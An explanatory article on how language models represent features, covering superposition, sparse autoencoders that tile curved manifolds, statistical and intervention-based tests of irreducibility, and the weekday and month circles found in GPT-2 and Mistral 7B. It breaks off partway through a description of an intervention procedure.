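# Irreducibly multidimensional features and how sparse autoencoders tile curved manifolds

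## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents some properties of text as points in a plane or a larger space, rather than as single numbers along a line. Such a feature is irreducibly multidimensional if no change of axes splits it into simpler properties. The best-known candidates are circles. For example, several models place the seven days of the week in order around a circle. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break a model's internal states into parts, can only add up straight directions. They tend to tile a circle or any other curve, which means covering it with many narrow units that are each active on a short stretch. Tiling makes it harder to list or count what a model represents, because one curve can appear in the list as seven items or as several dozen.

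### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. This list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and several thousand in larger models. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the later layers use only these points as input.

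Researchers mostly study the whole vector of activations and the directions in its space, because many single neurons match no concept that people would recognise (Bau, 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). Reading one neuron at a time occasionally works.

A direction is an arrow of length one in that space. A property lies along a direction if the activation vector contains a positive multiple of the arrow whenever the text has the property, and the multiple grows with the property's strength. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that older language software assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer example from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction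 that tracks descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and references to it.

When a text has several properties at once, their arrows add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the resulting activation vector as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the direction of the i-th feature and the number fᵢ is that feature's value on this token. To read a value back, take the dot product of x with vᵢ: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. A neuron in the next layer can do this in one step. That is a large part of their case for expecting directions and not some more exotic format, since a network consists mostly of weighted sums of this kind.

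The term "feature" is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions (any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron), used the last, and warned against settling on one too early. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) use a simpler definition, in which a feature is a function that maps some of the possible inputs to a vector with one or more dimensions and is active on those inputs. For instance, a function that maps each integer token to its value is a one-dimensional feature that is active only on integers.

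### Superposition

An n-dimensional space can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can have grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model uses such slightly overlapping directions to store more features than its activation vectors have entries. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up a small amount of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

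Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-or-off features. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. This readout is correct unless both features are on, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one in ten thousand, and the readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear readout can account for at most half, however rare the features are.

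The same approach works for three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength t, the three dot products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no feature is active. So superposition is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

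Elhage and colleagues found such arrangements in small networks that they trained to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, they kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% they kept all five, as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

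### The linear representation hypothesis

Put directions and superposition together and the result is the picture of activation vectors behind most work on sparse autoencoders. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims:

1. Each feature is one-dimensional: a single number times a fixed direction.
2. An activation vector is a sparse sum of features: of the very many that the model can represent, only a few are active on any one token.

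The second claim can hold without the first. Engels and colleagues keep the sum but let each term be a short list of numbers instead of a single one:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

Here fᵢ is a vector of perhaps two or three numbers, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into its own low-dimensional subspace, nearly orthogonal to all the others. If every fᵢ has only one entry, this reduces to the older hypothesis. Researchers have since disagreed about which of the two claims should be called "linear".

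### How a sparse autoencoder works

Even if the hypothesis is true, the feature directions still have to be found. Older methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most, return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions. That is too few for a model in superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a much larger dictionary of directions from unlabeled activation vectors.

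It has two layers. The first, the encoder, contains a large number of units, or latents. Each latent takes the dot product of the activation vector x with its own learned weights wᵢ, adds a learned offset bᵢ, and passes the sum through ReLU:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The number zᵢ is the latent's activation. A negative offset works as a threshold, so that the latent stays at zero unless x points far enough its way. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the vector. Each latent has a decoder direction dᵢ, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant vector c:

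x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts all the weights, offsets and directions to make one quantity small, averaged over a great many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents at once, and the decomposition would explain little. The formula assumes that each decoder direction has length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction before adding it to the loss.

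This form of the penalty, called L1, adds to the loss in proportion to the total activation, so a latent stays on only where it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. The TopK rule, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled up at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. An L1 penalty biases the reconstruction because it pushes down every active latent, including the ones that ought to be active. TopK leaves the latents it keeps at full size, but it allows every token the same number of latents whether its text is simple or not.

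Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activation vectors. In the largest, roughly 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and only 7% were dead. But when its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own vectors, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power, so the reconstructions leave out much of what the model uses.

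Templeton and colleagues call the units of their autoencoders "features". Shi and colleagues prefer "latents", because whether a unit matches one of the model's features has yet to be established. "Latents" is the better term when discussing curves, since the loss does not favor units that match the model's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every vector perfectly if its decoder directions densely covered the whole space, but we would learn nothing from it.

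For curved features, it matters that a latent always adds the same direction and that its activation never goes below zero. A single latent can therefore trace only a ray starting at zero. Even a full straight line through zero takes two latents, one for each side.

### Intrinsic dimension and span dimension

"One-dimensional" can refer to a shape's intrinsic dimension or its span dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of quantities needed to locate a point on the shape. The span dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the shape, whether or not that subspace passes through zero. A bent line has an intrinsic dimension of one but a span dimension of at least two.

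| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 (distance along it) | 1 |
| Arc | 1 (distance along it) | 2 |
| Circle | 1 (angle) | 2 |
| Surface of a sphere | 2 (latitude and longitude) | 3 |

An arc and a circle both have intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 2, although only the arc has ends. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't limit span dimension. One number is enough to locate a point on a helix, but the helix spans three dimensions, and a curve that keeps turning into new dimensions can span as many as the activation vector has.

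In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model activation vectors using features that each have a few intrinsic coordinates. A smooth map turns these coordinates into a curve or surface, known generally as a manifold, which lies in a flat subspace of somewhat higher dimension. Bhalla and colleagues concede that their use of the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", since nobody has shown that the shapes in real models meet the strict mathematical definition.

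Engels and colleagues define a feature's dimension as the length of its vector, so it depends on how many dimensions the feature's values span, not on the number of underlying quantities. For example, temperature is a single quantity, but a feature that stores it along an arc has more than one dimension because an arc does not fit along a single direction.

### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week are the standard example. Engels and colleagues found them in order around a circle in GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B, a larger open model. In an idealised circle, day k sits at the angle 2πk/7, with coordinates cos(2πk/7) and sin(2πk/7), so neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart and Sunday is next to Monday.

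In practice the picture has one more dimension, because features vary in strength. Take the point for Tuesday and scale it down, as one would for a text in which Tuesday is only faintly present: the point slides towards zero along a ray. Chris Olah makes this argument for manifolds in general in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). If a larger multiple means more of the same thing, every point of the manifold has its own ray, and the whole manifold shrinks to zero together. For a circle, the points are

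p = s(a + r cos θ · u + r sin θ · v)

where s is the strength, θ the angle, r the radius, u and v two perpendicular arrows in the plane of the circle, and a the arrow from zero to the circle's centre, at right angles to that plane. With s fixed, p runs round a circle. As s varies, the circles stack up into a cone with its tip at zero, a shape with intrinsic dimension two (angle and strength) and span dimension three. (If a is zero, the cone collapses into a flat disc.) Engels and colleagues saw the signs of a cone in their data. The direction of greatest variation was an intensity that set the radius of the circle, and the circle itself usually showed up only in the second and third principal components. And because there are only seven days, what the models mostly fill is seven rays on the cone, like the ribs of a half-open umbrella.

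The circle can be counted as a single two-dimensional feature, the day of the week, whose value is a position on the circle, or as two one-dimensional features, the cosine and the sine. The second count would be consistent with the first claim of the linear representation hypothesis. But the cosine and sine depend on each other, since fixing the cosine leaves at most two possible values for the sine, and any other pair of perpendicular axes in the plane would serve just as well.

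Alternatively, there could be seven features, one for each day, each with its own ray. Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, as Olah notes, but a continuous manifold has infinitely many rays and no reason to prefer any of them. For weekdays, the seven names do give a reason to choose seven particular rays. But within the plane of the circle, a readout along Tuesday's direction gives 0.62 on a Monday, far more than the slight overlap that superposition allows for. This is heavy interference if the days are seven separate features, but if they are one feature, the overlap is useful because it places Monday next to Tuesday.

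All three descriptions reproduce the same seven points exactly, so we cannot choose between them by how well they reconstruct the points. Engels and colleagues instead ask whether any rotation and shift would split the distribution of points into parts that are independent or never occur together.

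## When a multidimensional feature counts as irreducible

Engels and colleagues published this test at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It requires only a cloud of points. Each token on which a feature is active adds one point, which is the feature's value on that token. The points follow a probability distribution p that depends on how often each value occurs in text.

### The definition

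Take a feature f whose values are lists of two or more numbers. Rotate the list with an orthonormal matrix R, which preserves all lengths and angles, add a constant shift c, and cut the result into two shorter lists, a and b:

Rf + c = (a, b)

The feature is separable if, for some R, c and place to cut, the two parts are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

It is a mixture if, for some R, c and place to cut,

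p(a, b) = w · p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) · p₂(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

where δ(b) puts all the probability at b = 0. So a share w of the points lies exactly in the flat slice where b is zero, and the remaining points lie elsewhere. (Engels and colleagues write p for all of these distributions. The subscripts here keep them apart.) They also require the two distributions to be disjoint, meaning that no region has positive probability under both. A feature that is separable or a mixture is reducible, and every other multidimensional feature is irreducible.

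Each clause excludes one kind of multidimensional feature that can be reduced to simpler ones. The separable clause excludes pairs like latitude and longitude, which appear together whenever a text names a place but which Engels and colleagues take to be independent. The mixture clause excludes features like "breed of dog" if a model gives each breed its own direction, because a text about a poodle doesn't use the beagle direction.

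### Two scores instead of a yes or no

Real activation vectors are too noisy to satisfy either equation exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace each clause with a score. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where the minimum runs over all the rotations and cuts. I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one part tells us about the other. It is zero only when the parts are independent, so a low S means that the feature nearly splits.

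The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

where the maximum runs over all directions v and offsets c. Each choice of v and c picks out a flat band: a strip around a line if the feature has two dimensions, a slab around a plane if it has three. The band's half-width is ε times the root-mean-square distance of the points from its centre line or plane. M is the largest share of the points that any one band can hold. A high M means that the feature is close to being a mixture.

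*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, gives a simple example. Suppose an apparently two-dimensional feature f is really two features, one along e₁ and one along e₂. Only the first is active on 60% of the tokens, and only the second on the other 40%. With v = e₂ and c = 0, v · f is zero on 60% of the tokens, so the mixture index is about 0.6.

For a feature in two dimensions, a single angle fixes the rotation. Engels and colleagues estimate S as follows:

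1. Subtract the mean from the points and rescale them so that their root-mean-square distance from zero is √2.
2. Rotate the cloud to each of 1,000 angles.
3. At each angle, clip the cloud to a square six units wide, divide the square into 40 by 40 cells, and count the points in each cell.
4. Treat the counts as the joint distribution p(a, b), sum over rows and columns to get p(a) and p(b), and compute the mutual information from these.
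5. Keep the lowest of the 1,000 results.

Finding the best band for M is harder, because a small move of a hard-edged band usually leaves the count inside it unchanged, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Engels and colleagues therefore start with soft edges, so that each point counts as partly inside, and sharpen the edges gradually over 10,000 steps. They then report the share of points inside the final hard-edged band.

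An imperfect search makes a feature look less reducible than it is. A coarse set of angles can miss the one with the lowest mutual information, and gradient descent can settle on a suboptimal band. Small samples bias the separability test in the same direction, because chance patterns in a mostly empty grid look like dependence.

### Gaussians, one-hot codes, places and circles

A Gaussian cloud, the bell-shaped distribution in two or more dimensions, is separable however stretched or tilted it is. Rotating the coordinate axes to line up with the cloud's makes the coordinates uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates of a Gaussian are independent. But the cloud's mixture index is very low. At ε = 0.1, the value Engels and colleagues use to rank features, the best band runs through the middle and holds 8% of the points. So a low mixture index alone does not make a feature irreducible.

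The Gaussian case also shows that the parts need not be meaningful, since the definition only requires that some split exists. If a model stored people's heights and weights as a tilted Gaussian cloud, the rotation would split it into something like overall size and heaviness for a given size, not into height and weight. If the cloud were round, any pair of perpendicular axes would split it equally well.

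A one-hot code is reducible because it is a mixture, even though its parts are not independent. If seven equally common dog breeds each have their own direction, the seven points are the corners of a six-dimensional simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of a triangle. Being a poodle rules out being a beagle, so the parts are dependent. But a single flat slice contains six of the seven corners, so the mixture index is 6/7, or about 0.86, which is high enough to count as a mixture.

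Engels and colleagues treat latitude and longitude as separable, but whether they are depends on which places people write about. If most of the place names in a corpus were in western Europe, the eastern United States or south-eastern Australia, longitude would nearly determine latitude. Three clusters that do not lie on a line cannot be independent along any pair of axes. The textbook example of a reducible feature would then fail the separable clause, although nobody would say that latitude and longitude had become a single quantity.

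A circle with every angle equally likely is irreducible because it is neither separable nor a mixture. It is not separable because its two coordinates depend on each other whichever way the axes point. On the 40 by 40 grid, we calculated a separability index of about 2.5 bits. It is not a mixture because a straight line meets the circle in at most two points, and any two of its infinitely many points have probability zero.

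Even without noise, though, we calculate its mixture index as 0.22 at ε = 0.1, which is not especially low. Let the circle have radius 1, and let the band's centre line pass at a distance t from the circle's centre. The points' root-mean-square distance from that line is √(½ + t²), so the band's half-width is 0.1 × √(½ + t²). A band through the middle, with t = 0, crosses the circle steeply and holds only 4.5% of it. The band that holds the most lies at the rim, where the circle runs almost parallel to it. With t = 0.887, this band extends from 0.773 to 1 from the centre and covers a 79-degree arc, or 21.9% of the circle.

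For comparison, Engels and colleagues ran the test on made-up distributions. They describe one with 7.94% of its points in the band as unlikely to be a mixture, and one with 25.90% as likely to be one. A perfect circle falls between the two, closer to the likely mixture. The index depends heavily on ε, and the circle's index drops to 0.07 at ε = 0.01.

### Seven points on a heptagon

The idealised weekday feature consists of seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, rather than a full circle. Engels and colleagues do not work through this case, so the analysis here is ours. Whether the feature counts as irreducible depends on how one reads the mixture clause.

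Under the printed formula, the heptagon formed by the seven days of the week is a mixture and therefore reducible. If a is a day's position along the line through Monday and Tuesday, and b is its distance from that line, then b is zero for those two days and nonzero for the other five. This fits the formula with w = 2/7, and the two groups of points do not overlap.

This reading counts too many features as reducible. A line through Monday alone would also satisfy the definition, with w = 1/7. Any multidimensional feature that takes a finite number of values would be reducible in the same way, so the definition could not distinguish reducible from irreducible features for days, months or any other short list.

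But Engels and colleagues also explain disjointness in words, as meaning that "the two features a and b cannot be active at the same time". If "active" means nonzero, every point must have a = 0 or b = 0, so all the points must lie on two perpendicular lines. Each line meets the circle in at most two points, so the two lines can hold at most four of the heptagon's seven corners. At least three corners therefore have both a and b nonzero, which makes the heptagon irreducible under this reading.

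This stricter reading gives sensible results in simple cases. The vertices of an equilateral triangle lie on a cross made of one side and the height that meets it, so a one-hot code for three items is reducible. The same construction works for longer one-hot codes. A square's vertices lie on the cross made by its diagonals. Among regular polygons, the pentagon is the first whose vertices don't fit on a cross.

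One could defend the formula by taking the parts to be "Monday or Tuesday" and "one of the other five days", which also never occur together. But this changes the meaning of "part" from a set of axes, as on the strict reading, to any subset of the values that happens to lie on a line.

The paper supports both readings. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues explain the mixture clause: an irreducible feature should fill its plane, and its probability should not be concentrated in any one region. A heptagon fails this condition because all of its probability is at seven points. Elsewhere, they note that the weekdays cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, and add that the softened definition does not require continuity. They then treat the weekdays as irreducible, so the strict reading seems closer to what they meant.

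The scores do not resolve the matter. At ε = 0.1 no band can hold three corners, so the mixture index is exactly 2/7.

| Distribution | Independent parts? | Mixture index (ε = 0.1) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Yes | 0.08 | Reducible |
| One-hot code, seven items | No | 0.86 | Reducible |
| Uniform circle | No | 0.22 | Irreducible |
| Heptagon | No (S = 1.95 bits) | 0.29 | Reducible by the formula, irreducible on the strict reading |

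A little noise lowers the heptagon's mixture index to that of a clean circle, so the index does not distinguish the two. If each day's points scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of a tenth of the radius, about a quarter of the points on the best line fall outside the band, and the index drops to about 0.21. The index does separate both shapes from a one-hot code, as long as we measure the code in all six of its dimensions.

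That last condition matters in practice. For features with more than two dimensions, Engels and colleagues project the points onto planes spanned by neighbouring principal components, score each plane and average the results. But a one-hot code for seven equally common items contains planes in which its seven corners form a regular heptagon. In such a plane the mixture index is 2/7 instead of 6/7, and the projection alone can't distinguish the code from a circular feature. Its variance in other dimensions and the order of the items would distinguish it. A one-hot code varies just as much in its remaining four dimensions, and it contains a heptagon for every possible order of the items, so PCA would not favour the one in which Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday.

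### Objections to a statistical test

Engels and colleagues concede that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". The cloud of points shows which values occur together, but not how later layers use them. A model might combine latitude and longitude in a single step to compute a distance, even if the two were independent in the text. Or it might separately read two quantities that tend to rise and fall together. The test could classify the first pair as reducible and the second as irreducible, which is the wrong way round if we want to know what the model treats as one variable.

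Whether a feature counts as irreducible can also depend on the text used to measure its distribution, even when the model stays the same. On a heptagon, the mixture index is at least the combined share of the two most common days. In a corpus of office email where Monday and Friday made up 60% of all weekday mentions, it would be at least 0.6, the same as in the example of two features that never occur together. In a corpus that mentioned only those two days, the feature would have one dimension. Giving each day the same weight could fix this, but it requires deciding in advance which values should count, and the test is attractive because it can search for features that nobody has thought of.

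A third problem is that the definition allows rotations and shifts but no stretching or shearing. Suppose a model stores two independent quantities, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, along directions 60 degrees apart. The points fill a slanted parallelogram. No rotation turns this into a rectangle, so the coordinates stay dependent and the feature counts as irreducible, even though it is the sum of two independent one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues introduce irreducible features in words as those that cannot be written as such a sum, and by that wording the parallelogram is reducible. The problem is small when the directions are nearly perpendicular, as they normally would be in superposition, but it could matter for related quantities, which models may well store at narrower angles.

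The definition sets no cutoff for either index, so the scores give only degrees of reducibility, which Engels and colleagues describe as possibly subjective. They rank features by S × (1 − M), which they call one of many possible ways to combine the two indices. This ranking is useful for deciding which candidates to examine first. It is much less useful as evidence that a particular candidate is irreducible, especially since a noiseless circle, the model case of an irreducible feature, scores 0.22 on M, which is supposed to be low for such features.

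### A definition based on interventions

An appendix to the same paper gives a definition that does depend on what the model computes. It starts with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed question about the output. For example, the prompts could be the 49 that combine seven weekdays with seven durations, such as "Two days from Monday is", and the question could be which weekday the model ranks highest.

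Suppose we take the activation vectors for two of these prompts at the same layer and position, replace the first vector's component in some subspace with the second vector's component, and run the remaining layers. The subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts, the model then gives the answer it would have given to the second prompt. The whole activation space always qualifies, so Engels and colleagues single out the representation spaces with the fewest dimensions, which they call minimal. They call a minimal representation space with more than one dimension a multidimensional representation.

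This avoids several of the difficulties with the heptagon. It depends on whether some single direction would be enough, not on how often each day occurs or whether a line passes through two of them. The corners of a heptagon have seven different positions along almost any line, so one number could in principle identify the day. But if the later layers read the angle, changing only one coordinate would move the point off the circle, and the model would presumably often give the wrong answer, though one would have to run it to find out.

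Engels and colleagues then call a representation space reducible if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces whose effects can be computed separately and added without changing the answer. Read literally, this requires each half to determine the whole answer by itself, so the definition would apply to duplicate copies of a variable and not to complementary parts. Latitude and longitude would be irreducible in any task that needs both, because swapping in the latitude alone would not produce the other prompt's answer. A minimal space could also never be reducible, since either half would be a smaller representation space. Minimality is therefore the more useful notion for our purposes.

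Engels and colleagues considered this kind of reducibility important but did not adopt it as their main definition, because it needs a specific set of prompts. A researcher must already suspect that a model represents weekdays before writing 49 questions about them, whereas the statistical test can run on thousands of unlabeled clusters. The two definitions suit different stages of the work, and they later intervened on the circles they had found.

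### Atoms of a whole dictionary

Both definitions apply to one candidate feature at a time. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), what counts as a basic feature instead depends on the most economical description of everything the model represents. Their criterion is a rival to the one above because it treats every atomic feature as one-dimensional from the start.

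The starting assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation vector is a sum of at most K of M directions, each in a positive amount. A second assumption is that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, which guarantees that the amounts can be recovered from the vector. The M directions and the rule for how much of each to use form the atomic dictionary.

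The main theorem compares the atomic dictionary with any dictionary that describes the same vectors exactly and meets the same condition on cancelling. If the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any such dictionary is either the atomic dictionary itself or less efficient. It cannot use fewer than K directions per vector, and if it contains fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K for some vectors. Peng and colleagues illustrate why with an invented word, "sidewalktree". The word saves space for someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk. But to describe a tree alone, that person needs a second word to cancel the sidewalk, so "tree" and "sidewalk" would be the better pair.

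The theorem shows that atoms are unique if they exist, but it does not show that they exist. To test the idea, Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of nine sizes on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the decoder directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that many directions are stable. The researchers have not yet run the tests on the internal activation vectors where the weekday circles appear, which they call a natural next step.

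For circles, they propose that the curve comes from how atoms activate together. They fed 366 dates, from "January 1" to "December 31", to one of the embedding models and kept only the activations of twelve latents related to months. A PCA of these twelve numbers showed a curved structure much like the one in the full embeddings, although it did not use the decoder directions. They found the same with eight latents and 374 colours. A circle in a PCA plot is therefore compatible with one-dimensional atoms. But they chose the latents by exploratory inspection, and twelve latents can reproduce a curve whether or not those latents match anything basic in the model.

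The theory's assumptions rule out building a full circle around zero from atoms in its plane, although Peng and colleagues do not say so. Any three directions in a plane have a combination that cancels exactly, so if K is at least two, a plane can contain no more than two atoms. Positive amounts of two atoms reach only the wedge between them. A circle whose centre lies away from zero could be built from three atoms, but these would be active together almost everywhere on it, and the theorem cannot distinguish atoms unless they also occur separately.

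So the weekdays should occupy a different number of dimensions under each account. If they are seven atoms, their vectors should span about seven dimensions, and the circle is only the most visible part of that space. An irreducible circle spans two dimensions, or three if the strength of the feature also varies.

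## Days and months as circles in language models

Engels and colleagues searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders for candidate features to test for irreducibility. They expected an autoencoder to cover a multidimensional feature with many latents whose decoder directions lie close together, so the feature should appear as a cluster in the dictionary.

### Clustering the decoder directions

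The search has three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity of each pair of decoder directions, which is their dot product if both have length one, and group similar directions into clusters.
2. Pick a cluster, run the autoencoder on a large set of activation vectors, and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. The sum that remains is the part of each vector that this cluster accounts for. Ignore tokens on which none of the cluster's latents is active.
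3. Apply PCA to these partial reconstructions and examine the points in the planes of neighbouring components, either by eye or with the separability and mixture indices.

In the simplest version of step 1, two latents are linked if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and each connected group of latents is a cluster. Because links form chains, one cluster can contain latents that point in nearly opposite directions. For example, if seven latents are spaced evenly around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its neighbours and −0.90 with the latents on the far side. At a threshold of 0.5, the links between neighbours put all seven in one cluster.

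Engels and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data. Each point had ten coordinates and lay on one of two circles, with equal probability. One circle was in the plane of the first two coordinates and the other in the plane of the third and fourth. They trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on these points, and each latent that stayed in use lined up almost exactly with one of the two planes. Clustering the latents into two groups separated the planes, and reconstructing the points from each group alone recovered its circle almost perfectly. The test was easy because no point combined the two circles and the researchers supplied the number of clusters. In a language model, each activation vector is a sum of many features, and nobody knows how many clusters to expect.

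### Three circles in GPT-2 and two in Mistral 7B

Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters and looked through roughly 500 of the clusters. In three, they found circular arrangements, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, all in order. The circle of years is odd because 1900 does not follow 1999. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) also examined years in GPT-2 small and found hints of a logarithmic scale, with recent years further apart than early ones.

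For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents from layer 8 to its two nearest neighbours, dropped the links below 0.5, and got about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but no other clear cases. The weekday cluster appeared over a middle range of thresholds, so it did not depend on one particular setting. Low thresholds merged everything, and high ones left each latent alone.

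A few other tokens appear in the Mistral circles. "Weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" lies between December and January.

Engels and colleagues then scored all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters with S × (1 − M), the product described in the previous section. The weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. This is a good result for a test that uses no information about calendars, but the researchers had already picked out these three clusters by eye. The ranks also depend on how one combines the two indices, since an alternative ranking put the months 105th. The researchers were unsure whether they had missed the meaning of some other high-scoring clusters, so we cannot tell how many of those are false alarms.

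Averaging each cluster's score over up to four planes also makes the ranking less reliable. The calendar circles appear mostly in the plane of components 2 and 3, while the other planes show the cone from the side or the remaining variation. A cluster with a perfect circle in one plane and nothing informative in the other three could therefore rank below one that scores moderately well in all four.

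*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives some idea of what the other clusters look like. It reports a similar clustering of published autoencoders for the same two models. For each cluster with more than three latents, it divides the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to account for 80% of the variance of their decoder directions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. We calculate that the ratio would be between 1.25 and 1.5 even if the latents in a cluster were all perpendicular to one another, assuming that the PCA subtracts the mean. So the typical cluster has some shared structure, but it is far from a large set of latents lying in one plane, especially in Mistral 7B.

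Engels and colleagues found only five circles in about 2,500 inspected clusters, and all five concern the calendar. They list several possible reasons for finding so few: they may not have recognised other features, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. They cannot tell from their search which of these reasons apply.

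### Circles without arithmetic

Counting days is an obvious task for testing whether a model uses the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues used the 49 weekday prompts mentioned in the previous section, each introduced by "Let's do some day of the week math." They wrote 144 similar prompts for months, combining twelve months with twelve durations. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month had the highest logit (the score a model assigns to a possible next token) among the valid answers.

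| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 | 12 |

The two larger models do well on months and only moderately on weekdays, where their errors differ. Of Mistral 7B's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 are exactly one day too early, as one would expect if its position on a circle were slightly inaccurate. Llama 3 8B gives Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 wrong answers, whatever the right answer is, which looks more like a preference for those two words. Neither model can do the same sums when the prompt states them as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

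GPT-2 has both circles but performs at chance on both tasks. So a circle does not show that a model can count around it, and we need another explanation for why the circle is there.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to word counts. How often two months appear near each other in text depends only on the interval between them, so March and April are related in the same way as April and May. They prove that this symmetry produces circles in word-embedding models, and their predictions also match the geometry in large language models. Deleting every sentence in which two months occur together does not remove the circle, because other words still carry the seasonal pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports ordered circles for the weekdays and months in small autoencoders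 trained only on which words occur together in web text, a task that involves no arithmetic.

Seven days can also share so few dimensions because a token can name only one of them. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network to store two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The network put each group in its own five-dimensional subspace, perpendicular to the other. Features within a group overlapped, but this did little harm because they never had to be read at the same time.

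Huang and Hahn suggest that each such group is one irreducible multidimensional feature in Engels and colleagues' sense. Twenty features in five dimensions cannot each have their own axis, so no rotation separates them all, even though parts that never occur together are supposed to make a feature reducible. The same applies to seven days in a plane, at least on the stricter reading of the mixture clause. If this is right, a set of separate, mutually exclusive items could pass the test for irreducibility just because the model packed them into so few dimensions. The word statistics explain why Tuesday sits between Monday and Wednesday, which exclusivity does not.

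### Moving a point around the circle

Since a circle can form without being useful, Engels and colleagues tested use directly, by changing a model's position on the circle and checking whether its answer changed to match. The procedure for weekdays was as follows:

1. Collect the activation vectors at the day token for all the prompts, at one layer, and reduce them to their top five principal components. Call this map W.
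2. Fit a circular probe P, a linear map from these five numbers to two. For a prompt that names day k, the target is the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).
3. Choose a different day and compute its point c on the circle.
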